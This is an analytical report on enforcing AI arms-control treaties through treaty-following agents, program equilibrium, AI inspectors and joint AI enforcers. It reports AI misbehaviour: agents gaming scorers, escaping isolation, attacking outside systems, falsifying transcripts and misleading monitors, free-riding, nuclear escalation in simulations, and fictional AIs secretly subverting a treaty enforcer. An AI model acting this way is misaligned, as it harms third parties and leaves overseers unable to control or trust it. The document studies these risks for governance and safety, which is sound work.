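A treaty-following agent carries out its government's instructions unless they would breach a designated treaty. Two or more states would designate a treaty by negotiating an ordinary written text, naming it as the one their agents must obey, and promising to deploy only agents built to obey it. Because agents can read very long documents quickly, the treaty could be much more detailed than usual. It could contain rules for a particular data centre, different duties for each state, or rules that take effect only when a certain technology appears. The states could also designate a declaration that isn't legally binding on them and have their agents treat it as binding.

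They would also have to decide which agents to cover. If the treaty covered only the armed forces' agents, a government could give a forbidden task to another ministry. *Treaty-Following AI* focuses on agents that governments deploy and suggests that states could pass laws requiring companies to use compliant agents too. Such laws would be essential for a limit on frontier AI, since private companies do most of the training.

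Before it accepted a goal or took an action, the agent would reason through the legal question in writing:

1. It looks for ways in which the goal or its own plan might conflict with the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works out the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of the treaty's tribunal, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach, and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty allows.
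5. It refuses if the risk is too high, and may suggest a lawful alternative. Otherwise it goes ahead.

Suppose a treaty caps each training run at 10²⁵ operations. An official asks an AI agent to take a model already trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and train it for another 2 × 10²⁴. The extra training is under the cap if it counts as a new run, but if it continues the old one, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the cap. According to its preamble, the treaty is meant to limit how capable models become, which favours counting the two together. If the agent assigns this reading an 80% probability of being right, and the treaty allows at most a 10% risk of a breach, the agent refuses.

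The appeal to purpose in this example comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the standard rules of interpretation. Interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They also consider what the parties later agreed and how the parties have applied the treaty. If the meaning is still unclear, they may consult the records of the negotiations.

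An agent that searched the internet for evidence of state practice would be easy to mislead. The paper describes a network of websites that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence chatbots, and a government could spread false legal evidence in the same way. The parties could avoid this by restricting agents to authenticated records. They could also write their own rules of interpretation and set up a tribunal, which could rule on hypothetical cases before real ones arose. Agreed rules and a tribunal seem the better option for an AI treaty, because terms such as "training run" have no settled legal meaning and human judges would make the final decisions.

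Even with good evidence, two agents may read the same clause differently. Government lawyers often choose a defensible reading that suits their employer, and the paper predicts that states will want their agents to do this to some degree. Small differences may not matter in a trade agreement, but under a training cap, each side's agents could keep finding plausible reasons to allow slightly more training.

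### Who answers for the agent

Treaties bind states, and an AI agent has no duties of its own under international law. *Treaty-Following AI* recommends leaving this unchanged, because treating agents as legal persons could separate them from the governments that deploy them and make it less clear who is responsible. Developers would instead build agents to follow the treaty, much as they already train models to follow a written set of principles.

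If nobody is legally responsible for an AI agent, its breach of the treaty may not count as a breach by the state. A clever agent might also conclude that the treaty doesn't apply to it, since it is neither a party to the treaty nor an official of a party.

The paper would close the gap by attributing the agent's conduct to the state. It relies on articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for bodies that depend on it completely, bodies that act under its instructions or control, and conduct that it adopts as its own. A government gives its agents their instructions and computing power and can switch them off, so the paper argues that existing law can cover them. Some lawyers disagree because, under the commission's commentary, an act of state must involve an act or omission "by a human being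 or group". States could settle the question with a clause making each of them responsible for every AI agent it deploys. If an agent then broke the treaty, the injured state could lawfully respond, for example by suspending some of its own obligations.

The largest problem the paper leaves open is how one state can know that another's agents are treaty-following and remain so. A government could run unrestricted agents in a hidden data centre, or through a company that was private only in name. Inspectors could compare the weights of a running model with those of an approved copy. Agents could also connect regularly to a certified server that audited a random sample of their legal decisions. Neither check would detect an undeclared model.

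Another difficulty is that developers replace their models every few months. The treaty could require agents that help build their successors to make those successors treaty-following too, but this might mean giving the agents more access and authority than a government would accept. Teams of agents are also a problem, because ten agents could each carry out a lawful part of an unlawful project, and each could reason that the breach lay in what the others did. According to the paper, the scheme is meant for more capable agents than today's, which are too unreliable for it in any case.

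### Programs that read each other's code

If each state could examine the other's agents, it could make its cooperation depend on what it found. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) showed that this can change the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma even when the players meet only once.

In the earlier example, projects A and B get 3 each by sharing and 1 each by withholding, while a project that shares alone gets 0 and its rival gets 5. Now suppose that neither project decides directly. Each submits a computer program that reads the other's program and then decides. Both submit this one:

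*If the other program is identical to this one, share. Otherwise, withhold.*

The programs match, so both share and each project gets 3. If A submits any other program, B's program detects the difference and withholds. A then gets 1 by withholding or 0 by sharing, so it has no reason to switch, and neither does B. In the ordinary game, A's choice has no effect on B's, but here changing A's program also changes what B's program does.

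Two programs that always withhold are also stable, so the projects still have to settle on the cooperative one. They must also agree on its exact text, because a single extra space would make both withhold. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a program that doesn't require matching text. It shares outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. Two such programs always share, even if different people wrote them differently, because the chain of simulations eventually ends with one that shares outright. Against a program that always withholds, Oesterheld's program shares only 5% of the time. The withholding program then gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, much less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

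These results assume that each side sees the program the other will actually run, and that nobody can alter or bypass it afterwards. Governments don't meet these conditions. A state could show a cooperative agent and order its human staff to cheat, although this would become harder as AI took over more of the work.

Reading a modern AI model's code also reveals much less than reading a two-line program, because researchers can't reliably predict what a model will do from its weights. Tennenholtz's example suggests a partial solution, since two files can be checked for an exact match without understanding either. If the United States and China both used the same treaty-following model, each could confirm that the other was running an exact copy. They would first have to agree on a model that both could trust, and would also have to compare the models' instructions.

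### An enforcer that both sides build

A small extension of this idea is to build a single system and give it power over both parties. The mildest version might hold a deposit from each state and pay it to the victim of a breach. A stronger one could control the switches that disable AI chips, and its designers could try to ensure that it used them only after a breach and not in an unrelated crisis. The enforcer that Finnveden and colleagues describe has military power.

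They also explain how such a system might keep to the original agreement. The parties would keep an unchanged copy of the AI they had agreed on. In a dispute, they would start several fresh copies, give each a different summary of the facts, and let the copies compare their conclusions. A majority vote would remove random errors. The systems that did the daily work would frequently return to a tested state, and others that had seen less of the outside world would supervise them. Before any of this, the parties would test the AI in simulated crises. The United States and China would each have a strong motive to look for signs that it favoured the other.

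Finnveden and colleagues think AI of roughly human ability would be enough for an institution of this kind. The institution wouldn't have to compete with less restricted AI systems if it could prevent others from using them. But it could prevent their use only if it was already stronger than any of the parties, or controlled something they couldn't do without.

An institution could also begin with modest guarantees, enough to keep it stable for a few decades, and strengthen them as people learned more. A cautious treaty might give its enforcer a five-year term. Letting either state dismiss the enforcer at will would be too cautious, because a state that wanted to cheat would dismiss it first. But if neither state can dismiss it, both have to live with any mistakes they made in designing it.

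The main attraction of an AI enforcer is that it would carry out a threat when a government might not. By the earlier formula for inspections, a state that gains 10 by cheating and pays a penalty of 30 if caught is deterred by a 25% chance of detection. If the state expects the victim to forgive half of all breaches, the average penalty falls to 15 and the required chance of detection rises to 40%. An enforcer that always imposed the agreed penalty, even when both governments would rather let the matter drop, would bring the required chance back to 25%.

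*AI 2027*, a work of fiction that the AI Futures Project published in 2025 as a forecast, includes such an enforcer. In one of its two endings, arms control talks between the United States and China stall because neither country can check what the other is doing. The two countries' superintelligent AIs then propose replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. New tamper-evident chips that can run only Consensus-1 would replace the existing ones. Both governments accept, but the AIs have secretly been pursuing their own goals and design Consensus-1 to serve those instead of the treaty. Governments might have to rely on AI to build a real enforcer, and the story shows how that could undermine the plan, though it is not evidence that it would.

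### One breach under each arrangement

Suppose states A and B agree to cap training runs at 10²⁵ operations and to send each other their new alignment results every month. B secretly starts a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 H100 chips. It passes the cap after 28 hours and would finish in just under 12 days. While studying the new model, B's researchers discover a better way to detect deception. They don't share it, because the result would show that they had a larger model than the treaty allows.

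| | AI inspector | Treaty-following agents | Joint enforcer with control of declared chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detecting the run** | Reports a breach at its next inspection | Recognise the breach, but tell A only if the treaty requires it | Sees the run as it happens |
| **Preventing it** | Cannot | Refuse to take part | Stops the chips at the cap |
| **Punishing it** | Leaves this to A | Leave this to A | Applies the penalty in the treaty |
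| **If the data centre is hidden** | Sees nothing | Fail if B uses people or other agents | Cannot stop the run, but can punish B once someone finds it |
| **The unshared result** | Can report that B withheld something | Send it, if the treaty requires this and they have access | Can hold back A's results until B shares its own |

The inspector's value depends on how often it reports. With weekly inspections, A would hear of the breach by the ninth day, when the run was about 70% complete, and could still demand that B stop. With monthly inspections, B might already have the finished model by the time A heard. The inspector is unusually good at finding the unshared result, because it could read B's research files and report that B was holding something back without saying what.

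Treaty-following agents would do most to prevent the breach if B depended on them to write its code and manage its chips. B's leaders would then have to assemble a human team or use unapproved agents, which would take time and leave more evidence. They might instead divide the work into ten runs of 10²⁵ operations and combine the results, so that each agent saw only a run within the cap. To prevent this, the treaty would have to count such runs as one. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that a state soon notices if a promised transfer doesn't arrive, but may take much longer to learn of a breach inside another government's networks. A would therefore notice if B's monthly report didn't come, but not if it omitted one result.

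The joint enforcer could stop the run at the cap, before B gained anything. It could then apply the penalty the two states had chosen, such as disabling a third of B's declared chips for 90 days. The size of the penalty should depend on how easily the enforcer could reverse it. If it stopped an innocent company's chips for a day by mistake, the company would lose a day's work, but a mistaken military strike could start a war.

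If B hides a data centre, all three arrangements depend on someone else to find it first. An enforcer could look for the site itself if it were allowed to search all of B's territory, but no great power has ever granted a foreign inspector that kind of access.

A and B could also combine the two less powerful arrangements. The inspector would check that the agents in B's declared data centres were the approved treaty-following ones and report only yes or no. This would fill much of the largest gap in the treaty-following proposal, and neither state would have to give a machine power over its chips. Humans in A would still have to decide whether to impose punishment.

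## Would AI enforcement work? The argument premise by premise

As long as humans decide on punishment, they may hesitate or forgive. The argument for giving the job to an AI enforcer rests on five premises:

1. People can define defection well enough for a machine to act on the definition.
2. Developers can build an AI that acts on that definition and nothing else.
3. Each party can confirm this without trusting the other.
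4. The enforcer has enough access and power to make defection unprofitable, and nobody can capture it.
5. People can correct its errors without letting a defector switch it off.

The full argument fails if any of these is false. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. But the weaker forms of AI enforcement can manage with less:

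| Premise | AI inspector | Treaty-following agents | Joint enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition | Needs it for one question at a time | Need it for every order they receive | Needs it to be precise enough to punish on |
| 2. Acts on nothing else | Needs it, but humans can review a verdict | Need it in all their work | Needs it almost without exception |
| 3. Confirmation | Needs it for one small system | Need it for every agent a state uses | Needs it before handing over any power |
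| 4. Power without capture | Needs access but no power | Need governments to depend on them | Needs all of it |
| 5. Correction | Easy, since humans can overrule it | Fairly easy, since humans can do the task instead | Hard |

### Can people define defection?

Some breaches are easy to define, such as exceeding a cap of 10²⁵ operations. If the enforcer controls the declared chips, it can count the operations as they happen.

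But a cheat may be able to build the dangerous AI the parties fear without crossing the line they drew. *Treaty-Following AI* counts loopholes among the main obstacles to agreements on AI, and warns that agents might exploit them whether or not their government told them to. AI agents are already good at exploiting loopholes. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to use a known flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag, as proof. Within hours, some agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce them without breaking in, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

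Negotiators could respond by letting the enforcer act alone only on breaches it can measure, such as a run that exceeds the cap on declared chips, and having it refer everything else to a human tribunal. The premise would then hold for limits on computing, at least until better algorithms make the limits obsolete. It still wouldn't hold for a promise to share safety work, because people can disagree about whether a company has withheld a relevant finding. If the enforcer punished doubtful cases, companies would have a reason to send each other large numbers of trivial reports.

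### Can an AI act on the definition and nothing else?

Developers already train models to follow written principles, and an enforcer's rules could be much narrower. The incidents of 2026 show that models can still stray far from their instructions.

In the ExploitGym test, some agents were given impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to cheat. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag, so they thought the right flag alone would not be enough. Although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Amodei called them "a fanatically devoted collective". One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and some took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks so that the others could learn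 from the result. About 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their task.

METR's account has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the text notes it.

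Anthropic's models had attacked outside systems too. The company first described three cases in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, and later found a fourth, which dated from January. In each case a model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The prompt said that it had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the test wrongly and left it connected. In its later assessment, Anthropic described what the models did:

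- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to the main public store of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional one.
- **An internal research model** attacked real systems, then stopped when it realised they were real. When researchers re-ran it from earlier points, it usually carried on.
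- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into other organisations' systems after it tried and failed to abandon its task.

Anthropic first thought these were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model wrote that it might do harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

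Accidental internet access can't explain every unauthorised action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions.

An enforcer with the same faults could be dangerous. If told to stop breaches, it might read an ambiguous log as a breach and then explain away the evidence that it was wrong. But these models were running without their usual safeguards and had been told to hack something. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done, and no goal beyond the assigned task. In a simulated version of the test, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models took such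 actions only after saying, correctly, that the test was a simulation.

A rate of 30% would be intolerable in an AI that could disable a country's chips. For now, the best protection is to limit what the AI can do. If a sealed AI inspector can send out only one word, its worst mistake is a false verdict, which humans can check before anyone acts on it.

### Would AI systems punish, and would they back down?

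None of these incidents involved an AI deciding whether to punish a cheat. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested that decision in a public goods game, in which everyone benefits from a common pot but each player would rather let the others fill it.

Seven AI agents played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens, chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them, and decided how many tokens to put in its group's pot. The researchers multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. Agents in the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens. They could keep each of these tokens, spend it to give another agent one token, or spend it to take three tokens from another agent.

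If all seven agents are in one group, a token in the pot returns only 1.6 ÷ 7 = 0.23 tokens to the agent that contributed it. An agent therefore gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20 of its own instead of contributing them. The others have to spend at least six tokens on punishment to cancel that gain, and each would prefer that another agent spend them.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
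|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | Close to 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The models that reason at length before answering contributed less than most of the others, and two of the reasoning models in the table often contributed almost nothing. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. But reasoning doesn't always lead to free-riding, since o3-mini at its medium setting never did it.

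All the models preferred rewards to punishment, whereas the humans punished more than they rewarded. Llama matched human contributions with hardly any punishment, but its group contained no free riders, so nobody needed punishing. The prompts gave the agents no goal and didn't tell them to enforce anything, while a joint enforcer would have explicit orders and would lose nothing by punishing. The result is more worrying for a scheme in which each state's agents have to give something up to police the other's. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may behave differently.

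In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) found that AI models behaved aggressively in simulated nuclear crises. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and secretly chose their real one, from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In a few cases, the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

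Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an attack that was already extreme. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when losing. On average, the models did what they had announced about 70% of the time.

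All the players were AI models, so the games can't show whether people would have been more restrained. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But Payne's models played leaders who had territory and reputations to lose, and an AI enforcer would have neither.

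Testing an AI enforcer in advance could miss dangerous behaviour. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time in crisis games without a deadline, but every time in games with one. Testers who had tried only the open-ended games would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious. The parties would have to test the actual enforcer in the job it would do, including under time pressure, and they might still miss a condition that changes its behaviour.

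### Can each side check it without trusting the other?

The United States and China could train an AI enforcer together, using data and code that both had inspected. Each could later confirm that the model in use was an exact copy of the one it had approved, so neither would have to rely on the other's claims about it.

But two identical files can have the same fault. An AI may also have hidden loyalties, which may be hard to find. Even a developer with complete access to its own model can misjudge it. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave as it did. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. In a joint project, each government would also have to consider that the other's engineers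 might be hiding something.

This leads to the objection that AI enforcement is circular. Rivals want an enforcer because they don't trust each other, but to build one they would have to pool engineers and chips and believe that nobody had corrupted the result. If they trusted each other that much, they might not need an enforcer.

Supporters can reply that rivals could start with an inspector, which requires less trust than a powerful enforcer. Suppose a sound inspector would benefit state A by 2, while a corrupt one would give it false confidence and so harm it by 1. By the earlier formula for trust, A needs to be 1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 33% sure that the inspector is sound. If a sound enforcer with control of A's chips would benefit A by 10, but a corrupt one would harm it by 90, A would have to be 90% sure. Two governments that could never agree on an enforcer might therefore agree on an inspector,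 and use it to learn whether each keeps its promises.

It is less clear that the inspector's good record would justify giving it more power. If it made no mistakes in 52 weekly tests with known answers, the parties could be 95% confident that its error rate on similar tests was below about 6%. But they would learn little about how it would behave if it controlled the chips. In Payne's games, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but at the higher levels of escalation most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Starting with narrow inspectors answers the circularity objection for inspection, and perhaps for treaty-following agents if the inspectors can check them. It only partly answers the objection for the joint enforcer, because rivals who had learned to trust each other would still need a reason to trust the machine.

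### Can it be strong enough and still safe from capture?

If every declared chip had an off switch, an enforcer could stop a forbidden run before the cheater gained much. Automation can also make a threat more credible. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because humans have less control over them.

However, the power that makes an enforcer effective also makes it worth capturing. Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 30 if the enforcer catches it, which happens 90% of the time. The expected value of cheating is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 30 = −26, so the state complies. Now suppose the state could try to capture the enforcer, and with it the rival's chips, for a gain of 300. If a failed attempt also leaves it with −26, trying is better than complying when the chance of success is above 8%. If the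 enforcer controlled less, so that capturing it gained the state only 50, the chance would have to be above 34%.

Agents in the ExploitGym test studied ways to fool the scorer, tamper with it or alter the records it would read. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An enforcer that relied on logs from a state's own computers would face similar attempts, backed by a government's resources.

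A cheat may be able to mislead an AI enforcer without breaking in. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that look for sabotage and reckless behaviour in a model's written reasoning would have caught its three main incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. Another set of monitors, designed to block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. An enforcer should therefore check what the chips are doing and give little weight to the accused party's account.

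The parties could also divide the enforcer's powers. One system might detect breaches while another controlled the switches and could use them only after passing a second, independent check. A thief would then have to capture both systems. But the incident at OpenAI also showed that agents can cooperate even when their developer has tried to keep them apart, so two copies of the same model might not be independent.

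Dividing and limiting the enforcer's powers makes it safer but weaker. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for the right to stop a training run. A safe amount of military power is much harder to find, because a machine strong enough to defeat the United States or China would be the most valuable thing in the world to seize, and the most dangerous if the second premise were false.

### Who can overrule it?

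An enforcer will sometimes punish an innocent state, since even good inspectors raise false alarms. Somebody must be able to stop the enforcer, but a state that is cheating will also want to stop it.

| Who can stop the enforcer | If it punishes an innocent state | If a cheat wants to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Either state alone | The victim stops it at once | The cheat stops it at once |
| Only both states together | The rival may refuse, especially if it benefits | The cheat needs its victim's consent |
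| A panel with judges from other countries | The victim waits for a decision | The cheat has to persuade the panel |
| Either state can suspend a penalty for a week, but not lift the cap | The victim gets relief while the panel decides | The cheat delays its penalty but can't resume the run |

The last arrangement is the most promising, because it separates prevention from punishment. A state that dishonestly stopped a penalty would gain only a week. But it works only for reversible penalties, since a panel can do nothing afterwards for the victim of a missile strike.

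Keeping an enforcer open to correction also makes it harder to train. According to a spokesperson, Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. A joint enforcer would have to accept correction from both governments together but refuse it from either one alone. It would also have to recognise instructions forged to look as if they came from both. So developers would have to teach it to resist some of its human overseers, which is close to what they try hardest to prevent in other models.

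An AI enforcer should also be able to hand a case back to humans. The early Opus 4.6 attacked other organisations after it found no way to abandon its task, so an enforcer that doubts its evidence needs an easy way to stop and ask for human judges. Those judges would also need to hear from the accused. In Payne's simulation, a player could see that its rival had attacked but not that the attack was an accident. An enforcer that saw only a forbidden training run would likewise not know whether it was deliberate.

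### A bad treaty, perfectly enforced

Even a faultless enforcer could do great harm if it enforced a bad treaty. Negotiators might set a cap so low that it blocked useful medical research, or so high that it prevented nothing. They might also preserve one country's advantage, or write rules that suited the companies that advised them.

Countries can escape bad treaties today partly because enforcement is weak. They reinterpret a clause, ignore a minor breach, or leave. A treaty that both sides privately think is foolish can simply fall out of use. An AI enforcer would remove much of this flexibility, and the more faithfully it applied the text, the more it would matter whether the text was wise. Finnveden and colleagues thought that an institution defended by AI could last for millions of years.

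Amending the treaty requires the parties to agree, and a state that benefits from a bad rule will veto the change. Suppose a cap costs country A 3 a year more than a sensible one would, and gives country B an extra 1 a year. B has no reason to agree to a better rule unless A pays it at least 1 a year, and a government may be unwilling to pay a rival to correct a mistake. If the treaty expires after five years unless both renew it, A loses at most 15 and B has to negotiate.

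Expiry brings back the danger that a party will cheat near the end of the term. The enforcer could reduce this danger by keeping control of the chips until the last day and then returning both sides' chips at the same moment. The parties would also have to make sure that the enforcer couldn't extend its own term. A short term is worth the risk for a first treaty, because its negotiators will know less than later negotiators about how such enforcers behave. A short term would also make the treaty easier to negotiate.

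### Should AI have that kind of power?

In November 2026, leading AI developers publicly disagreed about whether people should ever give decision-making power to AI. Their debate was about society in general rather than treaties, but giving that power to a joint AI enforcer would be a clear example of what they disagreed about.

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning, similar to the argument for self-driving cars, is that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it may be irrational or even unethical. Mills quoted Amodei as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over".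 Amodei had also said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries used them first.

Others accept such a future without much enthusiasm. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an AI developer at a large company who expected a permanent handover. "It's not my preferred outcome," the developer said, but still "much better" than everyone dying. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this the "silent consensus". In a Harvard lecture, which he adapted for publication as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he said that it exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable" and urged his audience to reject it, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

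Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Five days after the Axios story, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should "maximize human empowerment".

Amodei answered that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that gains in efficiency or security could never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He said he opposes letting AI govern but often supports letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different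 in their products". Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that readers could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit.

Amodei's distinction is useful whether or not he has always kept to it. An inspector that counts chip-hours and reports to human judges is completing a task. Treaty-following agents are closer to governing because they can refuse a government's order, but people wrote the rule these agents follow and can still do the work themselves. An enforcer that punishes a government against its will is governing, even if its rules are narrow, and its supporters would be asking voters to give up some self-determination for security. If anyone gave the enforcer weapons, it would also conflict with the understanding Bessent described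 after the Shenzhen summit, under which humans would always take part in military decisions.
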